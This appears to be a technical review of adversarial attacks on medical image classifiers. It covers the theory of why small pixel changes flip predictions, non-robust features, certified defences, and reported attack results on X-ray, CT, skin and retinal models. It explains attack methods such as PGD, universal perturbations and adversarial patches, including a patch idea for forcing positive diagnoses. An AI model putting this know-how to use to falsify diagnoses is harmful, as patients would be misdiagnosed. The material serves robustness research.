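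A real model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. When Lemay and colleagues applied their averaging technique to a model that grades knee arthritis, the limits of agreement narrowed from 0.16 to 0.07, but accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The "repeated" knee image was a mirror image of the first, so this was an easier test than a second X-ray. Lemay and colleagues advise reporting accuracy and repeatability together, and that advice applies to every measure of drift.

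Low drift is also the wrong goal when the disease itself has changed. If a tumour grows between two scans, the score should rise, and a model with a very small Lipschitz ratio might be unable to respond to a faint early lesion. A perturbation can also change the correct diagnosis. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget can always succeed by turning the image into a real example of the other class, in which case the model is right to change its answer. In medicine this can happen at quite small budgets, because the visible sign of a disease may be a few pixels that differ only slightly from their surroundings. A budget large enough to erase a faint nodule no longer tests stability, so someone qualified has to check that the diagnosis still holds after the perturbation.

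Repeated images help distinguish a change in the patient from variation between images. Suppose a patient's score falls by 0.15 after three months of treatment. If the model's limits of agreement for two images taken on the same day are ±0.10, repeat variation is unlikely to explain the fall, though a different scanner or protocol still could. A fall of 0.05 would be well within those limits.

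## Theory: why many tiny pixel changes can move a prediction

Hirano and colleagues found that adversarial patterns flipped far more decisions than random patterns of the same L2 norm. Most of the arithmetic behind such a gap appears in a simple linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results.

### The linear case

For an image with n pixels, the score of a linear model is

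s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image shows. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from brightening every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and darkening every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so

largest change = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

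Random sign noise also moves every pixel by ε, but a coin toss decides whether each one goes up or down. The contributions mostly cancel, and the average change is zero. Because the variances of independent contributions add up, the standard deviation of the change is

typical random change = ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂

A 224 by 224 grey image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose every weight is 0.001 and ε, the change to each pixel, is 0.004, or one grey level. The adversarial perturbation moves the score by 0.004 × 0.001 × 50,176, or about 0.20. A random perturbation typically moves it by 0.004 × 0.001 × 224, or about 0.0009. The ratio is 224, the square root of the number of pixels. The random perturbation would move the score as far in the same direction only if all 50,176 of its random signs matched those of the adversarial one.

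Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. If only 100 pixels had nonzero weights, all equal, the ratio would be 10. Whether a shift of 0.20 matters depends on the scale of the score and on the patient. If w·x is the log-odds of disease, as in logistic regression, the shift raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.55. For a linear model, ‖w‖₁ is also the Lipschitz constant in the L∞ norm. If a patient's score is 0.10 above the threshold, the smallest per-pixel change that flips the decision is therefore 0.10 / 50.2 = 0.002, or half a grey level.

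Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 and tested it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack (ε = 0.25) left the digits readable but raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tested whether training a small neural network on images with random sign noise would protect it. Its error rate under attack was 86%, compared with 89% with no protection and 18% after adversarial training. This result is expected from the linear arithmetic, since random noise almost never points in the harmful direction and so gives the network little to learn from.

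However, a large number of pixels is not enough by itself to make a model vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists as a weakness of the linear explanation that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable. For example, suppose diseased images are brighter than healthy ones by 0.2 at every pixel. With the weights above, the two groups' scores differ by 10, and an attacker would have to change every pixel by 25 grey levels to reach the midpoint. If the disease brightens only 25 pixels by 0.2, the scores differ by only 0.005, and changing every pixel by one grey level can move the score by 40 times that difference. A linear model is fragile when the difference between the classes' scores is small compared with the total weight it places on the image.

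### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but for a small enough perturbation its score behaves almost as if it were:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

In a nonlinear model, the gradient takes the place of the weights, so the largest change in the output is about ε times the gradient's L1 norm. A random perturbation typically changes the output by about ε times the gradient's L2 norm. The gradient differs from image to image, unlike the weights of a linear model, so attackers usually compute a new perturbation for each image.

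*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures, before any training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows as the square root of the number of pixels. This growth is slower than in the example above because developers normally start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs. If each of n weights has a size of about 1/√n, their absolute values sum to about √n. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 would then make a network about seven times as sensitive to an attack with the same ε.

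The linear approximation fails at smaller changes than one might expect. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the linear explanation is literally true only if an image and its attacked version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' outputs along straight lines between ordinary images and the same images after FGSM, the one-step attack. The two ends lay on different pieces, and the lines crossed more pieces in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

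Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked three medical image classifiers with ε = 1/255. On skin images, accuracy fell to 30% under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and to 0.4% under PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step. PGD cannot beat FGSM on a linear model, so the gradient must have changed considerably within that tiny budget. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, though, FGSM alone cut accuracy to between 1% and 2%. The linear approximation explains well why coordinated changes do so much more than random ones, but it predicts less reliably how far a given network's score will move.

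Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, and so resists small pixel changes, while still giving different images different labels. Ordinary training does not find such functions, and researchers disagree about why.

### High dimension

According to one family of explanations, tiny pixel changes can move a prediction because an image can change in so many directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the newest version in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat". To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. They then measured how many independent directions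 the samples varied in.

For small colour photographs made of 3,072 numbers, the set of images that a model assigned to one class had about 3,060 dimensions, although real photographs of any one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the set of images labelled "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to an image that the model would label "cat". In a simplified geometric model, the average squared distance from a random point to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set grew from a few dimensions to all the dimensions of the space.

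If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional classes should be harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues found this correlation across 18 networks, but adversarial training could be lowering the dimension and raising the robustness separately. None of the images were medical. A more direct test would be to train one architecture on the same scans at several resolutions, provided the diagnosis remained visible at the lowest resolution.

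### Sharp loss surfaces and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation specific to medical images. They moved each image by up to 8/255 along two directions, one computed from the network under attack and one from separately trained networks, and plotted the loss for every combination. The loss rose very steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around everyday photographs. They attribute this mainly to the network being too large for the task. Their classifiers used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for large collections of everyday photographs, for a two-way diagnosis that needs only simple patterns. They suggest that the rich textures of medical images also contribute.

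Part of this explanation restates the problem. An attack succeeds because the loss rises steeply along its direction, so we can't identify the cause from the plots alone. We can test the claim about network size separately by training large and small networks on the same images.

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) compared five networks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal OCT scans. The networks had similar accuracy on unchanged images, but the simplest, with five layers, was the most accurate under attack on all three image types. ResNet-8 also did better than ResNet-50, and this comparison isolates the effect of complexity better because the two share a basic design. The published figures for the simplest network under PGD attack, between 78% and 93%, come from the attack strengths at which the networks differed most, so its advantage was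 smaller at other strengths.

After adversarial training, small networks no longer had a consistent advantage. Under attack, ResNet-8 beat ResNet-50 by 82% to 61% on chest X-rays but lost by 47% to 68% on OCT scans. The effect of size therefore depends on the images and the training method. The paper's advice to choose the smallest model that performs adequately is reasonable for a team that can't use adversarial training.

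### Non-robust features

The explanations so far treat the vulnerability as a defect of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often comes from real information in the data. They call any function of the image a feature, and with labels y of +1 and −1 they define two properties:

- A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
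- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for every image.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature. The linear arithmetic shows how one can exist. Suppose diseased scans contain a faint fixed pattern that shifts each of 50,176 pixels up or down by 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, and healthy scans contain the reverse pattern. Each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13 grey levels. No human reader could see the pattern. A linear model that adds the pixels the pattern raises and subtracts the pixels it lowers gets a signal of 0.001 × 50,176 = 50 against noise of 0.05 × 224 = 11, and misclassifies about four scans in a million. An attacker who may move each pixel by one grey level can turn a shift of +0.001 into −0.003, which reverses the pattern and makes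 it three times as strong. The model then misclassifies essentially every scan.

Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such a pattern. This also explains why attacks transfer from one network to another, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by mislabelling images. They took everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, chose a random target class for each, and added a small perturbation that made a trained network predict that class. They then labelled each photograph with its target class, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" even though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained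 information that helps a network recognise the target classes in normal photographs.

The random labels could have been weakly correlated with visible features, so Ilyas and colleagues also assigned labels by a fixed rule, under which every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. Visible features then point to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would do worse than chance, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

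Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every successful attack works this way. Crawford and colleagues also repeated Nakkiran's test, using perturbations that fool one network but not others trained identically. Networks trained on relabelled images with these perturbations scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. These perturbations exploit quirks of a single network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

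To find out how often perturbations exploit bugs, meaning quirks of a single network, researchers checked whether each perturbation also changed the average output of four sister networks that differed only in their random starting point. At ε = 1/255, 64% of successful perturbations had little effect on the sister networks, compared with only 0.2% at ε = 8/255. Very weak attacks on photographs therefore rely heavily on quirks, while stronger ones rely almost entirely on patterns that the networks share.

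The same study helps show how much a sharp loss surface matters. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that flattens the loss, raised accuracy under attack from 67% to 79% at ε = 1/255 and made bugs rarer. At 8/255, accuracy was below 1% with or without it. The method did not increase the size of the perturbation needed to alter the shared patterns, whereas adversarial training made it about four times as large. Sharpness seems to account for the bugs, and non-robust features for most of the remaining vulnerability. Nobody has yet separated the two in this way for medical images, where attacks often succeed at budgets of 1/255 or less.

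A related explanation, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that share its neurons. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. The overlap explanation is compatible with the one based on non-robust features. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and they overlap less.

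### Non-robust features in medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied the relabelling experiment to medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of standardised medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal OCT scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of abdominal organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). All images were 32 by 32 pixels.

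For each task, they trained a convolutional network with standard training and kept the training images that it classified correctly. They picked a random target class for each image and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD with ε = 4/255 until the network predicted that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with the target class. To a specialist, the new training set would look like the original images with the wrong diagnoses. They trained a new network on this set alone, without pretrained weights, which could have brought in other features, and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

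It did far better than chance on all five tasks. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.24% on PathMNIST, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, compared with 50%. Mouton and colleagues report results only for random targets, so visible features may have leaked slightly into the labels, as they could in the photograph experiment, but such a small leak is unlikely to explain results this far above chance.

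They also ran the opposite experiment, using adversarial training to discourage the networks from relying on non-robust features. They tested the networks on unchanged images, on MedMNIST-C (the same test images with simulated defects such as blur, noise and altered contrast), and under a strong combination of attacks at ε = 4/255. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the tasks.

| Task | Training | Unchanged images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
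|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

On corrupted scans from OctMNIST, which has four classes, the ordinary network did hardly better than guessing. Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On most tasks, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points.

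On PneumoniaMNIST, unlike the other datasets, adversarial training did not give the best results on corrupted images, and the network trained only on non-robust features also performed well on them. So a feature that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive blur or noise. On unchanged X-rays, the adversarially trained network scored 83.68%, only two points more than the network trained on non-robust features, so the patterns that human readers cannot see were nearly as informative in this task as the robust ones.

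Doubling the budget to 8/255 did not change the overall trends. Mouton and colleagues state several limits. The corruptions were artificial, and images from another hospital might give different results. They did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the gap. They tested only classification, using one convolutional design and small two-dimensional images. The small image size is probably the most important limit for clinical use. In the linear model, a coordinated perturbation has 32 times the effect of a random one at the size tested and 224 times at 224 by 224 pixels, so faint patterns can add up to a larger effect in larger images.

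### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation for why adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. They help a model classify ordinary images, and adversarial training stops the model from using them. Suppose a set of scans contains only two sources of information about a disease, the faint pattern described above and a visible sign that identifies the disease 80% of the time. An ordinary model can use the pattern to be almost perfect, but a model that must withstand changes of one grey level has to ignore it and can't do better than about 80%.

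Making a model robust does not necessarily reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which some classifiers are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and fragile. If visible signs are enough for a diagnosis, a model can in principle be robust without losing accuracy. With real medical images and current methods, however, greater robustness usually means lower accuracy. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* also reports lower accuracy on unchanged images after adversarial training.

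Which model is better for a hospital depends partly on how many of its images are degraded. On PathMNIST, the adversarially trained network scores 12.5 points lower than the ordinary network on unchanged images and 20.9 points higher on corrupted ones. The two would do equally well overall if about 37% of the images were as badly corrupted as those in the benchmark. For OctMNIST the figure is 24%. A well-run department would probably have fewer bad images than that and would do better with the ordinary network, unless it also faced attackers. Training on corrupted images might improve results with a smaller loss on unchanged ones.

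### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee instead of a test

No experiment with attacks can prove that a better attack doesn't exist. Randomised smoothing can, for a modified version of the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the classifier f on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, use a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, according to which the answer cannot change for any perturbation whose L2 norm is smaller than

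R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p must be above one half. Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a fraction p of a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof shows that, of all the classifiers that give an answer with probability p under this noise, the easiest to fool is a linear one, which has a flat boundary between the classes. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects its answer, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If 99% of the noisy copies stay on the image's side of the boundary, the image must be 2.33σ from it. Moving the image that far straight toward the boundary lowers the probability to 50%. Fooling any other classifier with the same p takes at least as large a change.

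With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of this size is 0.58 / 224 = 0.0026 per pixel, about two-thirds of a grey level. The noise needed to obtain this guarantee is much larger. Its standard deviation of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, and its typical L2 norm is 56, almost a hundred times the certified radius.

The guarantee also covers changes that should change the diagnosis. Erasing a nodule that is 3 pixels wide, 3 pixels high and 0.15 brighter than its surroundings is a change with an L2 norm of 0.45. If the certified radius is 0.58, the model is certain to give the same answer with and without the nodule.

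As with probabilistic robustness, the software must estimate p from samples, and it uses a lower limit. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 consecutive noisy copies that all get the same answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) says certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and notes that a small chance of a false certificate always remains. *RRISE* (2026) reduces this to a single run of a second network that predicts the result, although this is worthwhile mainly when many images need certificates from the same model.

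Smoothing lowers accuracy because ordinary networks make more errors on images with so much noise. Developers can reduce this loss by training the network on noisy images or by removing most of the noise before classification. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more detail.

### Certified segmentation and its cost

The same theorem applies to each pixel of a segmentation. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) introduced SegCertify for this, which leaves a pixel unlabelled if its predicted label varies too much across the noisy copies. Laousy and colleagues brought certification to medical segmentation and added a diffusion model, a type of image generator that is good at removing noise. They required at least 75% agreement. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.17.

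The table shows their certified Dice coefficients for one network, ResUNet++, on chest X-rays. The first row is for the ordinary network, with no noise and no guarantee.

| Noise σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

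Large organs keep nearly all of their accuracy, but the collarbones, which are thin, almost disappear at the highest noise level. The same might well happen to small lesions. The scores also exclude the pixels that the method left unlabeled (12% in the last row), which clustered around the collarbones. The loss of accuracy for small structures is therefore probably greater than the table shows.

Without the diffusion model, SegCertify needs a network trained on noisy images. That training alone lowered Dice on unchanged X-rays from 0.97 to 0.91 for the lungs and from 0.93 to 0.84 for the collarbones. Laousy and colleagues avoid this loss by leaving the segmentation network unchanged. Their guarantees are still modest, because the largest radius in the table, spread evenly over a 512 by 512 pixel X-ray, is a change of at most a third of a grey level per pixel.

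A smoothing certificate covers the predicted label but not the confidence score. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalCErt* that a classifier can keep the right label under attack while its confidence becomes badly wrong, which matters if a clinician acts on the confidence. They try to bound the change in confidence by multiplying the length of the confidence gradient at the image by the size of the perturbation. They then use the result to calculate how far confidence could differ from actual accuracy within each range of confidence scores.

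On eight MedMNIST tasks whose test images resembled the images used to set the limits, the limits held for 90% to 99% of these ranges. On three organ datasets whose test images differed, they held for as few as 23%, for one network under PGD. The slope can be steeper near the point where the gradient is computed, so the method only estimates how far confidence can drift, whereas smoothing provides a proof for labels.

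## Attack experiments on classifiers

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues attacked three yes-or-no classifiers: the pneumothorax network described earlier, one that checked retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, and one that distinguished melanoma from benign moles in magnified skin photographs. All three were ResNet-50 networks trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then on public medical images.

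The table gives the accuracy of each network. The PGD attacks had a budget of ε = 0.02, or about five grey levels, and the transferred attacks came from a separately trained ResNet-50.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
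| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

White-box PGD made the networks misclassify every test image, with an average confidence of 100%. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught none of these errors. The AUC fell to 0, below the chance level of 0.5, meaning every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one. The attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push each score, so the attacked scores still separate diseased images from healthy ones, but in reverse order.

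A patch is a picture pasted over part of the image, so it is visible and ε does not limit it. The same patch works on any image and in any position. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a dishonest eye doctor could fix one to a camera lens to make every patient's result positive. For the control, they made patches from unaltered images that the network had classified most confidently. On chest X-rays, these control patches left accuracy at 92.1% but lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance. Most of the test X-rays were probably healthy, so the network could stay accurate by classifying nearly all of them as healthy.

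### Cancer on CT, mammography and MRI

The 2018 experiments used a single PGD budget, so they do not show how small a perturbation would have been enough. Joel and colleagues tried a range of much smaller budgets. They trained separate VGG16 networks to distinguish malignant from benign lung nodules on CT (2,600 nodules), malignant from benign breast lesions on mammograms (1,696 lesions), and cancerous from non-cancerous brain lesions on MRI (4,000 lesions). Each dataset had equal numbers of both classes, and a third of the images were used for testing. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of white-box PGD.

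| Training | Budget ε | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.002 | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

The paper's abstract reports results from this table at two attack budgets without mentioning the change. The accuracies of 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4% are for ε = 0.004, while the accuracies with and without adversarial training are for ε = 0.002. At ε = 0.002, adversarial training raised accuracy on MRI from 24.3% to 87.2%, so the 6.4% figure is not the baseline for that gain. The paper's text overstates two of the gains, giving 42.9 percentage points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, when the accuracies differ by 40.8 and 62.9.

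For the ordinary networks, accuracy stopped falling at around ε = 0.004. On mammograms, the clean accuracy of 76.4% and the lowest attacked accuracy of 23.6% add up to 100%. The same is true of MRI (93.6% and 6.4%), and the CT figures add up to within about a point of 100%. This pattern would result if the attack reversed almost every decision, including the wrong ones, which then became right. The attack probably pushed each image away from the network's original answer rather than the correct one.

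Nearly every CT decision flipped, so the remaining 25.6% accuracy came mostly from nodules that the network had originally got wrong, not from nodules that resisted the attack. Similarly, the 6.4% for MRI reflects that network's high clean accuracy, not special fragility. If right and wrong decisions flip equally often, a flip rate of f turns a clean accuracy of a into a − f(2a − 1). At ε = 0.001, this formula implies flip rates of about 66% for CT, 59% for mammography and 37% for MRI, so the MRI network was the hardest to fool at the smallest perturbation size, despite having the lowest headline accuracy.

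Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.002, though accuracy remained 6 to 13 points below what ordinary networks achieved on unaltered images. The budgets used in training were at least as large, ranging from 0.002 to 0.004. Protection weakened against larger perturbations, and training with too large a budget stopped the networks from learning at all.

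Joel and colleagues also used the attack to look for errors the networks made on unchanged images. When they removed the 20% of test images whose predictions were easiest to flip, accuracy on the rest was 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammography and 98.8% for MRI. These figures imply that the removed images contained about 39% of the CT network's errors, a third of the mammography network's and 85% of the MRI network's. If how easily a prediction flips were unrelated to these errors, the removed images would have contained about 20% of them.

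This result is some of the best evidence that adversarial sensitivity is related to everyday reliability, because the errors occurred on unaltered images. The paper suggests sending images whose predictions flip easily to a radiologist. However, these images probably have scores near the decision threshold, and a hospital could find those without running an attack. The perturbations that identified them were also 0.0006 or less, which is probably too small for an 8-bit file to store.

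### One pattern for all images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the universal perturbation, a single change that can be added to any image, and used it to make classifiers mislabel most photographs. This attack requires less computation and is more practical than computing a new perturbation for each image, because the attacker does not need to see an image before altering it.

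Hirano and colleagues attacked medical classifiers with universal perturbations, which are single patterns added to every image. Their method starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images in random order. For each image, it computes an FGSM step and adds it to the pattern, keeping the pattern within a size limit. They tested seven network designs on skin lesions (seven classes), retinal OCT scans (four classes) and chest X-rays (two classes). The patterns changed between 70% and 92% of Inception V3's predictions. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 87.7% for skin lesions, 95.5% for OCT scans and 97.6% for chest X-rays.

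The other designs were also vulnerable. With patterns limited by their L2 norm, flip rates ranged from 88% to 95% for skin lesions, 50% to 73% for OCT and 49% to 82% for chest X-rays. The networks tended to put the attacked images into one or two classes. Inception V3, for example, assigned most OCT scans to choroidal neovascularization, an abnormal growth of blood vessels beneath the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes, so an attack that pushed every scan into one class would change about 75% of an accurate network's predictions. The observed rates of around 70% therefore indicate a nearly complete loss of diagnostic information, even though they are lower than those for skin lesions.

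A universal pattern can also make a model classify images as a diagnosis the attacker chooses. The table shows the share of test images that Inception V3 assigned to the target class. The patterns' L2 norm was 2% of the average image's for skin and chest images, and 6% for OCT.

| Images | Target class | Universal pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Melanoma | 94.4% | 12.2% |
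| Skin lesions | Ordinary mole | 93.3% | 65.6% |
| Retinal OCT | Choroidal neovascularization | 95.9% | 24.8% |
| Retinal OCT | Normal | 84.1% | 25.7% |
| Chest X-ray | Pneumonia | 93.3% | 47.2% |
| Chest X-ray | Normal | 96.1% | 52.8% |

The figures for random patterns are nearly the same as those for unchanged images, so they mostly reflect how common each diagnosis was. The network already classified about 65% of the images as ordinary moles, so the 93.3% for that class is less impressive than it looks. The melanoma result is more serious, because adding the same faint pattern to almost any skin photograph would produce a cancer diagnosis.

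Hirano and colleagues retrained Inception V3 on a mixture of clean images and images with universal patterns, and attacked it again with a new pattern. After five rounds, the flip rate had fallen from 70% to 13% for OCT images, but only from 92% to 82% for skin lesions. For chest X-rays it fell from 82% to 47%, but the network now classified most attacked X-rays as normal, so its output was still of little use. Retraining worked better against targeted patterns. Their success rate fell to the level expected without an attack for OCT and chest images, and from about 95% to 30% for melanoma. Accuracy on clean images did not change.

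An attacker may not need medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that patterns computed from everyday photographs also fool medical classifiers. It attributes this to transfer learning, the common practice of training a network on photographs and then adapting it to a medical task. Hospitals' control over their images would then protect classifiers less than it seems to, provided the attacker still has access to the network.

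### An attack measured in years

Some models return a quantity instead of a class. *Anatomical context protects deep learning from adversarial perturbations* (2020) describes attacks on networks that estimate a person's age from a three-dimensional MRI scan of the brain. The attacks increase the error in the predicted age. The natural measure of prediction drift is the number of years the estimate moves, because these networks have no decision threshold and therefore no flip rate.

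Measuring drift in years captures changes that a flip rate would miss. If a classifier sorted people into "under 65" and "65 or over", its flip rate would count a shift in estimated age from 64 to 66 but not one from 40 to 60. An age estimate can also keep moving as the perturbation budget grows, whereas a two-class decision cannot become more wrong once it has flipped. Researchers study the gap between estimated and actual age as a possible sign of disease, so a perturbation could make a healthy brain appear to be ageing abnormally fast.

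Imperceptible changes to the scans caused significant errors, and a single perturbation could cause them across a large batch. A hybrid network that also received features based on brain anatomy was much more robust than the conventional one. An attacker can corrupt only part of the hybrid network's input if the software calculates the anatomical features from the original scan, but might be able to change both the scan and the features if the software calculates them from the perturbed scan.

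### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a network that assesses image quality. A model observer is a program that stands in for human readers when physicists look for the lowest radiation dose at which faint objects remain visible. This one was trained on 30,000 CT images of a phantom, a plastic block containing cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide, scanned at eight dose levels. Human observers had rated from 0 to 3 how confident they were that a cylinder was present, and had marked its position. The network predicts both the rating and the position.

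With white-box access, FGSM changed up to 75% of the ratings at perturbation budgets (ε) between about 0.002 and 0.05. The paper describes these changes as visually imperceptible, although 0.05 is about 13 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. The attack changed the predicted positions less often, succeeding in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. Balli and colleagues also calculated 93 measures of brightness and texture, most of which hardly changed at ε = 0.001, so a check of overall image statistics would probably not detect the attack.

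They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. It searches for a small perturbation δ by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is positive while the network still gives its original answer, and c sets the balance between keeping δ small and changing the answer. It succeeded on 52% of ratings. After adversarial training, it succeeded on only 7%. In preliminary tests, training on a fixed set of perturbed images made in advance had brought no benefit.

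The fall in the attack's success rate from 52% to 7% probably overstates the improvement. An attack with no size limit should eventually succeed on nearly every image when the network has no defence, so a success rate of 52% suggests that the search often got stuck. After adversarial training, FGSM almost never succeeded at budgets up to 0.01, but it still changed about 60% of ratings near ε = 0.1. The training therefore protected the network against small perturbations but left it vulnerable to larger, more visible ones.

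Adversarial training did not measurably reduce the network's ability to detect and locate the cylinders. However, a plain cylinder in a uniform block is an easy case, because the network can rely on a visible sign and no anatomy interferes with detection. The large perturbations may also have changed the correct answer, since the task is to judge whether a faint object is visible, and a change of 25 grey levels per pixel could well affect that.

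*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested whether compressing a network protects it from attack, using 27,558 microscope images for malaria diagnosis. The compression method, quantisation, stores a network's internal numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals, so that the network can run on a phone or a portable microscope. In theory, the rounding might also absorb small perturbations. Quantisation made the study's main network, a vision transformer called Swin-Tiny, 3.9 times smaller and left it with 97.9% accuracy.

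The compressed network withstood FGSM, but white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network often used on phones, also fell to 0%. Swin-Tiny kept an accuracy of 81% when the attack came from a substitute model, which Hasan and colleagues describe as resistance. This is far better than the 0.01% to 38% in the 2018 transfer experiments, where the substitute had the same architecture as the target, but it would still mean about 190 errors in 1,000 images, compared with 21 without the attack.

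Large pretrained models have the same weakness, as Wang and colleagues' attacks on seven pathology foundation models showed.

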